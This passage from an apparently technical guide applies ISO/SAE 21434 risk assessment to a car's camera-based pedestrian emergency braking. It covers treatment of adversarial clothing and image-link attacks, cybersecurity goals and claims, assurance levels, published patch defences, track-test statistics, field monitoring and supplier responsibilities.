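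*E* also doesn't depend on when an alarm comes. Suppose the projected figure in row 5 deceives the example car for 62 frames, six to confirm the track and 56 until the car has stopped, and a plausibility check flags only the last 56. *E* is then about 0.1 and the risk falls from 4 to 1.3, although a car that always completes an emergency stop once it begins would still have stopped. Nobody has tested a monitor against the patterned jacket on this car, so the team would have to set *E* to 1 for that attack and leave the risk at 5.

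The paper proposes the adjusted formula and states that it is not part of the standard, which bases risk on impact and feasibility alone. A team that wants to use *E* can report it beside the unadjusted risk value as information about an existing control.

### Four treatments for two rows

The manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk. Rows 1 and 3 involve the same collision, but different treatments suit them.

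- *Avoid.* This means removing the source of the risk. For the jacket, the manufacturer would have to stop using a camera to detect pedestrians. In variant A, the car would then have no pedestrian braking at all, and it would hit people whom nobody had attacked. For the image link, the manufacturer could put the camera and the computer in one housing, so that there is no cable to tap. But that housing would still have to send something to the brakes, and an attacker can falsify a brake request without knowing anything about neural networks.

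- *Reduce.* If controls lower the jacket's feasibility from high to low, the risk falls from 5 to 3. If they only ensure that the car brakes late and hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h, the impact falls to major and the risk to 4. Doing both brings it down to 2. For the image link, the matrix has no value below 2 for severe harm, so better protection would not improve the number at all. It could still be worth having, because it would stop the feasibility from rising later.

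- *Share.* The manufacturer could take out insurance or make the supplier liable by contract. Either would help to compensate an injured pedestrian, but neither makes the collision less likely. For the image link, a contract that obliges the camera supplier to keep the data format confidential and report any leak would be more useful.

- *Retain.* It is hard to justify accepting a 5 for a fatal collision, particularly when UN Regulation No. 155 requires proportionate mitigations. Retaining the risk for the image link is defensible, provided the reasons are good.

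Breier and Hou accept a simpler attack as a reason to disregard a harder one only if both have the same consequences. Anyone who can open the car and work on the camera cable could sabotage the brakes instead, but the consequences would probably differ. A driver would notice damaged brakes at the first junction, whereas falsified images can go unnoticed until a pedestrian steps into the road.

The example therefore reduces the risk in row 1 and retains the one in row 3.

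### One goal and one claim

A decision to reduce a risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, which ISO/SAE define as a concept-level requirement associated with one or more threat scenarios. The goal for row 1 could read as follows.

> *Goal 1.* When a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver does not brake, an attack of high or medium feasibility must not prevent or delay emergency braking by changing what the camera sees. The goal covers attacks that use clothing or objects near the road, at car speeds from 10 to 73 km/h, by day and by night. It applies to any delay that causes a collision or raises the impact speed.

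The goal does not specify which controls to use. A cheap jacket that has no effect on the car does not violate the goal, even if its feasibility rating is high. Once the engineers achieve the goal, the remaining risk is at most 3, and the manufacturer still has to justify it.

When a manufacturer shares a risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records the reasons in a cybersecurity claim. For row 3, the claim could read like this.

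> *Claim 1.* The manufacturer retains the risk that someone fits hardware to the image cable and makes the detector miss a pedestrian. The risk value is 2 if the attacker has to break into another person's car and 3 if the owner does it. The manufacturer accepts the risk because each attack affects one car and requires an expert, several weeks, specialised equipment and confidential details of the image format. The claim is based on the assumptions that the format stays confidential and that nobody offers a ready-made device. The security team checks both assumptions every six months and repeats the rating if either no longer holds.

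The claim's assumptions matter most later, when changes to them could raise the risk. If the format became public, the risk value for an owner would rise from 3 to 4. A ready-made device would probably make the attack highly feasible and raise the value to 5. If the claim said only "low risk, physical access required", nobody would have a reason to reassess it after such a change.

Goals and claims then feed into the *cybersecurity case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable.

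### Assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility

Goal 1 does not specify how thoroughly the engineers must work or what strength a supplier should aim for. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 addresses both questions with cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL) and targeted attack feasibility (TAF).

Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, expected publication in October 2025. DIN lists a July 2026 draft, but there is no sign yet of a published edition after it, so details may change.

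A CAL applies to a cybersecurity goal. Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 describes four levels, but the PAS 8475 draft has only three, which Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* lists as basic, intermediate and advanced. "CAL2" can therefore mean two different things, so a contract that uses the term should name the document that defines it. The level affects which activities the engineers carry out, how deeply and formally they do so, and how independent the reviewers are. Wooderson proposes requiring no cybersecurity assessment at CAL1. At CAL2, the assessor would come from outside the team and have a different direct manager. At CAL3, the assessor would come from outside the department responsible for the work.

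Requirements inherit the CAL of their goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements. According to Lightman, the level should depend on stable factors and not directly on risk, which can change over time. Publishing a new pattern could raise a risk value overnight, but it should not change how carefully a supplier was required to work over the past two years.

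The stable factors are impact and attack vector, and attack vector causes the same problem here as in the feasibility rating. If the team classifies the jacket as a physical attack, Annex E assigns CAL2 out of four for severe harm, the lowest level it gives for that impact. Krzeszewski says teams may also consider architectural factors, with justification. One is how well a component is separated from the internet. By that measure, a camera behind a secure gateway could look well protected even though its lens faces the street. He also lists exposure and operational environment, which are better reasons to choose a higher level for Goal 1.

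TAF is the attack feasibility that should remain once the controls are in place. Wooderson (2025) says in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* that it is due to appear only in an informative annex. Krzeszewski gives three TAF levels, and combining each with the matrix shows the risk that would remain.

| Target | Feasibility after controls | Remaining risk, severe impact | Major impact |
|---|---|---|---|
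| TAF 1 | Medium | 4 | 3 |
| TAF 2 | Low | 3 | 2 |
| TAF 3 | Very low | 2 | 1 |

Goal 1 corresponds to TAF 2. In Lightman's example, a customer asks a supplier for TAF 1 on a component's communication path without disclosing the surrounding architecture. The camera supplier could meet such a target for the image link because most of the protection is in the supplier's own hardware and software.

The jacket is more difficult. The supplier controls the detector, but whether a run of missed detections prevents braking also depends on the tracker and, in variant B, on the fusion rule. If the car maker specified only "TAF 2", the supplier would have to guarantee the behaviour of a car it has not seen. The car maker would have to turn the target into a requirement the supplier can test, for instance that no attack scoring less than 20 points hides a pedestrian for more consecutive frames than the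 tracker can bridge.

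## Choosing controls, testing them and keeping the analysis current

Goal 1 requires that no attack of high or medium feasibility can prevent or delay braking by changing what the camera sees. No single control achieves this, because each obstructs only some branches of the attack trees. The table also covers the branches outside Goal 1.

| Control | Branches it obstructs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
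| Radar that can trigger braking alone | M1, M2, M3.1, M4 | Forged brake requests, and false braking through the radar (F5) |
| Consistency checks over time and depth | M1, M2, F1, F2 | Patterns computed to look consistent |
| Adversarial training | Computed patterns in M1 | Patterns unlike those in the training data |
| Patch detection or masking | Computed patterns in M1 | Patterns the filter does not recognise |
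| Certified defence | Small patches in M1 | Whole garments |
| Authenticated image link | Hardware on the cable in M3.1 and F3.1 | Malware on the driver-assistance computer |
| Authenticated brake request | M3.2, F3.2 | A compromised sender |
| Signed model files | Altered weights in M4.2 | Poisoned training data, a stolen signing key |
| Training-data provenance | M4.1, F4 | Manipulated images from a trusted source |

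The last four controls are ordinary security engineering. To authenticate the image link, the camera calculates a short tag from each frame, the frame's number and a secret key, and the driver-assistance computer repeats the calculation to check the tag. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching tag for a changed frame, and the frame number exposes replayed frames. If the image sensor calculates the tag, the computer can detect when electromagnetic interference has corrupted a row of pixels on the way to the camera's processor. If the processor calculates it, the tag matches the corrupted frame and the computer accepts it.

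The car should check a model file's signature at installation and at every start. Because a signature does not verify the training data, the supplier also needs provenance records, which give each image's source, its labeller and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. If a contractor is compromised, the supplier can use these records to remove everything that contractor supplied and retrain the model. The records cannot show whether the labeller was honest. To look for missing labels, the supplier can run a second detector, trained on other data, over the training images and review every unlabelled pedestrian it finds.

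### Consistency over time and depth

A consistency check compares two estimates that should agree for a real pedestrian. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a detector's boxes with the output of an instance segmentation model, which marks the pixels of each object. A pattern computed to fool the detector may leave the segmentation model's outline intact, so an outline without a box is a warning. The method needs no adversarial images or extra training, but the car has to run both models.

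*AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to detect inconsistencies between images taken by three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. The example car has one camera, so it could use only the comparison over time.

A simple depth check estimates a person's distance from the position of their feet, then calculates their height from that distance and the size of the detection box. A figure projected onto the road 15 to 20 metres ahead has a calculated height of about 33 cm, so the software can reject it. The check can fail if a parked car hides the lowest 80 cm of a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. If the pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall and 15 metres away, the software mistakes the lower edge of the visible part for the feet and calculates a distance of 39 metres and a height of 2.3 metres. A check that rejects anyone taller than 2.2 metres would discard this pedestrian.

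Attackers can also compute a pattern to pass such checks. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on camera drones that follow people. The attack optimises one pattern against several models so that their outputs agree with each other and across simulated frames. The paper reports that the attack bypassed several defences of this kind.

Clothing patterns have had mixed results against detectors that combine images over time. Huang and colleagues tested several on one such driving detector, Sparse4D-v3, which missed 36% of people in ordinary clothing. Two recent patterns left that figure unchanged. A T-shirt pattern from 2020 raised it to 65%, and AdvSerial, a newer attack, raised it to 66%.

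The tracker made a larger difference. With DeepSORT, which depends on detections, AdvSerial lengthened the longest gap in tracking from 10 frames to 74. With QDTrack, which also compares appearance across frames, the longest gap stayed at 13. With SiamRPN++, which follows a stored picture of the person, the gap rose from 6 to 8, but this tracker can only follow someone another program has already found. These tests simulated a roadside camera, so the numbers for a camera in a car may differ.

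### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers compute patterns against the current detector, add images of them with correct labels to the training data, retrain, and repeat. In general form, they look for the weights *w* that minimise

mean over *x* of max over *d* of *L*(*w*, *x* + *d*),

where *L* measures the detector's error on image *x* and *d* is the worst change the attacker may make. The car needs no extra computing time afterwards, but the detector usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images, and it learns only about the changes that the engineers included.

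Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, show how much this variety matters. They retrained three patch-finding programs on a large collection of patterns and tested them on two kinds of pattern outside it. On one kind, average precision for people rose from 4% to 71% with SAC but only from 18% to 22% with Ad-YOLO. The experiment tested patch finders rather than pedestrian detectors, but a supplier who retrains a detector faces the same uncertainty about unfamiliar patterns.

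*AdROD* (2026), a robust detector for driving, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates settings for another. Its threat model includes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws while running. This is a fair test, provided the attacker may also average over many random draws when computing the adversarial pattern.

### Patch filters

A patch filter looks for suspicious regions and changes them before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine of these filters and two certified defences, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) compared its own filter with several of the same ones on three detectors and also measured precision on clean images. The table gives average precision for people.

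| Defence | What it looks for | Attacked images (Zheng) | Attacked images (Ma) | Clean images (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31% | 69% | 94% |
| SAC | Pixels that a trained network classes as patch | 61% | 70% | 92% |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense detail | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a trained detector | 76% | | |
| PAD | Regions that do not belong to their surroundings | 76% | 87% | 94% |
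| NutNet | Blocks that a generative model cannot reproduce | 77% | 81% | 94% |
| DisPatch | Regions that change when a generative model redraws them | | 89% | 95% |

The filters barely reduce precision on clean images, but recall matters more for braking, and DisPatch reduced average recall on clean images from 72% to 71%. Averages can also hide that a filter works poorly with a particular detector. NutNet had the best average in Zheng's comparison but lowered precision on YOLOv7 from 65% to 64%.

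Filters also work against printed patches. Ma and colleagues filmed a person outdoors wearing a patch about 30 cm wide. In good light, the DisPatch filter reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 17% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 9% on Faster R-CNN. They counted a person as hidden whenever the confidence was 0.9 or lower, so these rates would probably be lower at a car's usual threshold.

Some of the best filters are too slow for emergency braking. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image according to Zheng and colleagues, and more than a minute according to Ma and colleagues. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds on a powerful data-centre processor. At 60 km/h, with a pedestrian visible at 40 metres, the example car has 1.18 seconds before it must brake. In that time, DisPatch could process three images one after another, just enough for a tracker that needs three detections, if none is missed. Ma and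 colleagues recommend DisPatch for offline work.

*PatchBlock* (2026) targets small embedded computers, which is closer to what a car needs. Against the 2019 patch, it restored average precision on one image dataset from as low as 14.28% to 92.86%. These figures look like 2/14 and 13/14, so the test set may have been very small.

An attacker who knows the filter can usually compute a pattern that avoids it. Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass and PAD fairly robust, because PAD relies on a complex model that makes it hard for attackers to calculate useful changes to the pattern. PAD's robustness may only mean that nobody has found a good attack yet, since attackers can replace such a model with a simpler approximation.

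A good test result can quickly become outdated. NAPGuard did well in Zheng's comparison, but it flagged AdvSerial in only 1 of 525 real images, compared with 133 for the 2019 patch. Huang and colleagues had smoothed the seams of their pattern, where NAPGuard tends to find something.

### Certified defences

A certified defence, such as ObjectSeeker, comes with a proof of robustness. ObjectSeeker draws a set of lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, masking one side and then the other. If one of the masks covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the pedestrian visible, the detector can still find them, whatever pattern the attacker chose. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the defence lowers performance on clean images by about 1%.

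ObjectSeeker's proof covers only patches that meet its assumptions, on images that pass the certification test. Most images in Ma's experiment contained several patches, which broke those assumptions. On the two detectors Ma tested it with, ObjectSeeker lowered precision from 70% to 50% under attack and from 95% to 90% on clean images. In Zheng's tests with a single patch, it raised precision on YOLOv3 from 32% to 69%, while NutNet, which has no proof, reached 87%.

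An all-over garment is the obvious problem for the example car, because a mask that covers the pattern also covers the wearer. Computing time is also a problem, because with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, the detector has to process 120 masked images for every frame.

Some certified methods guarantee only an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such a guarantee to images that the network already misclassifies. The car would detect a problem with the image, but the designers still have to decide whether it should brake.

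### The braking trade-off

The simplest stricter check is to require more consecutive detections before the tracker confirms a pedestrian. The table compares requiring three detections with requiring six at 60 km/h, assuming 30 frames per second and independent frames.

| | Three detections | Six detections |
|---|---|---|
| How long an attacker has to show a false figure | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
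| Ordinary pedestrian, visible at 25 m, detected in 90% of frames: confirmed in time | 98% | 64% |
| Pedestrian in a patterned jacket, visible at 40 m, detected in 50% of frames: confirmed in time | 94% | 22% |

The stricter rule stops very brief false detections, but a projector can easily show a figure for another tenth of a second. The rule also prevents the car from stopping in time for more than a third of ordinary pedestrians who appear late.

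Patch filters have a similar problem. In physical tests, Zheng and colleagues saw PAD misclassify people as patches and mask them. A filter can also cause false detections. Ma and colleagues found that some detectors reported the black areas left by PAD as objects. With SAC, the success rate of attacks meant to create any false object rose from 32% to 44% on one detector.

It is therefore safer to let most checks add a warning or a possible pedestrian, but not delete a pedestrian. Deletion needs stronger evidence, such as a radar that works well at that range and detects nothing on the road. Some false braking will remain. In the example, this is acceptable up to a limit that the team has to set and test, because an unbraked collision is rated severe and a rear-end collision only major.

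### A test campaign for the example car

Wooderson calls the verification and validation requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 "very high-level". ISO/SAE TR 8477 adds guidance but no new requirements, and will refer to SAE J3322 for test methods. The team therefore has to design its own test campaign, which could look like this for Goal 1.

| Stage | Set-up | Result that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Printed garments filmed at the height of the car's camera, from 45 to 5 metres | Detection rate and length of each streak of misses, by distance |
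| Replay | The same video through the production computer, with every control switched on | Added delay, track confirmed or lost |
| Simulation | Closed loop at 10 to 73 km/h, using the measured streaks | Impact speed, and the conditions closest to failure |
| Track | Soft dummy on a closed course, in the worst conditions from the simulation | Contact with the dummy and impact speed |

Every test stage needs runs with reflective strips, as well as the comparison runs with ordinary clothing and a random pattern. The people who compute the patterns should have access to the finished detector and its defences, because testing with older patterns gives little evidence of how the car would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

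Test distance is particularly important. Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, but the example car needs 10.2 metres to stop from 40 km/h. Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests are a better example, with at least 400 video frames for each detection rate and distance band. The team's simulator should replay whole streaks of misses, rather than delete detections one by one as Wang and colleagues' simulator did.

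On the track, the number of runs limits what the team can claim. If the car fails to avoid the dummy with probability *r*, the chance of no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 runs without a failure, the upper limit *r* is 4.9%, so the car could still hit about one pedestrian in twenty. One failure in 60 runs raises the limit to 7.7%, and the team would need 93 runs in total, with only that one failure, to bring it down to 5%. To show a rate below 1%, the team needs 299 runs without a failure.

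Sixty runs with one jacket on one afternoon test only that pattern in that light. Spreading the runs over several independently computed patterns and several days is better, although the result then applies to the mixture and not to each pattern.

Two speeds, two lighting conditions (day and night) and four kinds of clothing make 16 combinations. Testing each one 60 times takes 960 runs, or 160 hours at ten minutes a run. The team could instead screen each combination with five runs and reserve the full 60 for the few that determine a feasibility rating.

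False braking needs a different test, one that measures how often it happens in ordinary traffic. The team can replay recorded drives through the finished software. If 1,000 hours of driving produce no false braking, the true rate could still be as high as one event every 330 hours or so, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who drives 300 hours a year would experience nearly one a year.

### Re-rating the patterned jacket

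The worn pattern from public models scored 11 points in variant A. If the manufacturer adds a radar and lets either sensor trigger braking, an attacker also has to prevent the radar from detecting the pedestrian.

| Situation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Radar added, attacker weakens the pedestrian's echo | 17 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 30 | Very low | 2 |
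| Radar added, attacker picks a spot where parked vans mask the echo | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| The same spot, after 60 track runs without a failure | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |

The attacker will choose the scenario in the third row over the one in the second, where the control appears to work very well. A large metal van beside a pedestrian may well drown out the pedestrian's weak radar echo, and an attacker needs no radar expertise to find a street where this could happen. Until the team has tested this scenario, the residual risk is 4 and the car does not meet Goal 1.

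The last row uses the track result. As calculated earlier, a success rate below 5% means at least 45 evenings of attempts, which is more than one month. This holds only if the 60 runs took place beside parked vans, and a new pattern could invalidate it.

Reflective strips need the same treatment because they take no preparation or skill. After 60 successful runs with strips, that path scores 17 for elapsed time and 4 for window of opportunity, a total of 21, which means low feasibility and a risk of 3. This is now the easiest of the re-rated paths, so the residual risk for the whole threat scenario is 3, not 2. Under Goal 1, this is acceptable if the manufacturer justifies it and records the assumptions about the radar. The projected figure keeps its risk of 4 because the camera can still trigger braking alone.

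### Monitoring and reopening the analysis

Clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers the continual work of monitoring, evaluating the information collected, and analysing and managing vulnerabilities. Clause 13 covers incident response and updates once cars are on the road. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, drew on project work and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They found that the standard gives little guidance on updating a TARA, although UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep it current.

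Two terms in ISO/SAE 21434 can mislead newcomers. A "cybersecurity event" is any security information relevant to the item, so a relevant research paper counts even if no car has been attacked. "Triage" means only separating relevant information from irrelevant information. Grimm and colleagues propose also ranking it by urgency, based for instance on possible harm and the number of vehicles affected.

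They also give a rule for what to change. If new information concerns a known attack path, the team updates that path's feasibility and risk. If no path includes the weakness, the analysis has overlooked a threat and needs a new branch. When a consequence is observed, the team likewise revises the impact rating or adds a damage scenario. For the example car, these events should reopen the analysis.

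| Event | What the team reviews |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish an attack such as AdvSerial | The worn pattern's rating, and any control that the attack evades |
| The supplier retrains the detector | Every result measured on the old weights, including the 60 track runs |
| A new supplier or labelling contractor joins | Provenance, access to weights, and branch M4 |
| Engineers change the tracker or fusion rule | The tree itself, step L and the false-braking tests |
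| Someone sells a ready-made device for the image link | Claim 1 |
| A car fails to brake for a pedestrian | Both trees, together with the SOTIF team |

A published attack does not automatically raise the rating. AdvSerial used high-mounted cameras and research detectors, so the team should first run the pattern through its own image and replay tests. If these show several missed detections in a row near the braking point, the team should move on to the simulation and track tests.

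Attacks are harder to notice in the field because a car that misses a pedestrian registers nothing unusual. Subject to privacy rules, the car could save the last few seconds of video whenever the driver brakes hard while the object list is empty. Most recordings will show something harmless, such as a driver braking for a red light.

Incidents may also need a response before anyone understands the cause. Grimm and colleagues criticise the standard for starting incident handling only from within vulnerability handling, and suggest running the two in parallel. Their possible responses include temporarily reducing a function, but that suits AEB badly because switching it off would endanger the pedestrians the response is meant to protect. Temporarily changing the fusion rule or the detection threshold may be better, once the team has checked the effect on false braking.

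### Dividing the work with the supplier

The carmaker and supplier use a cybersecurity interface agreement to record who does what. Grimm and colleagues want it to specify what information the two exchange, how they exchange it and which rating method they use. The agreement also has to last well beyond development. A workable split of responsibilities for the detector is as follows.

| Task | Supplier | Carmaker |
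|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Follows research on detectors and patches | Follows field reports, complaints and collisions |
| Rating | Reports streaks of misses and the effort behind each attack | Works out the effect on braking, the impact and the risk |
| Retraining | Keeps provenance records, tests and signs the model | Repeats the vehicle tests, approves the update and checks that cars install it |
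| Incidents | Provides experts and data within an agreed time | Decides on containment and informs drivers and authorities |

Suppliers will be reluctant to hand over model weights, and carmakers may want to keep the fusion rule secret, but they can still exchange test videos and measured streaks. The agreement should require the supplier to tell the carmaker about a new contractor or a retrained model before delivery. Otherwise, the carmaker may rely on tests of a detector that its cars no longer use.

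### Questions for an auditor

ISO/PAS 5112, published in 2022, gives guidelines for auditing an organisation's cybersecurity management system. It suits internal, supplier and third-party audits, and an annex contains an example questionnaire. The audit covers processes and can use past projects as evidence, but a separate cybersecurity assessment judges the braking system itself. Auditors may also include activities that companies share under an interface agreement, such as monitoring and incident response.

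A second edition will replace it as a technical specification. The Serbian standards body's listing shows that the draft reached stage 50.00 on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue page lists it in the approval phase.

An auditor who wants to know whether the processes work for pedestrian AEB could ask these questions.

- Which detector version, threshold and fusion rule do the current ratings assume, and do the cars on the road use them?
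- What was the last published attack that the team reviewed, and why did it change the rating or leave it alone?
- For each defence that lowers a rating, who tried to defeat it with full knowledge of how it works?
- How many independent track runs support each "low" or "very low", and what was the dummy wearing?
- When the team last tightened a check against false braking, how many more real pedestrians did the car miss?
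- Where did this training image, picked at random, come from, and who labelled it?
- If a car hit a pedestrian last night and nobody knew why, who could order a response today?
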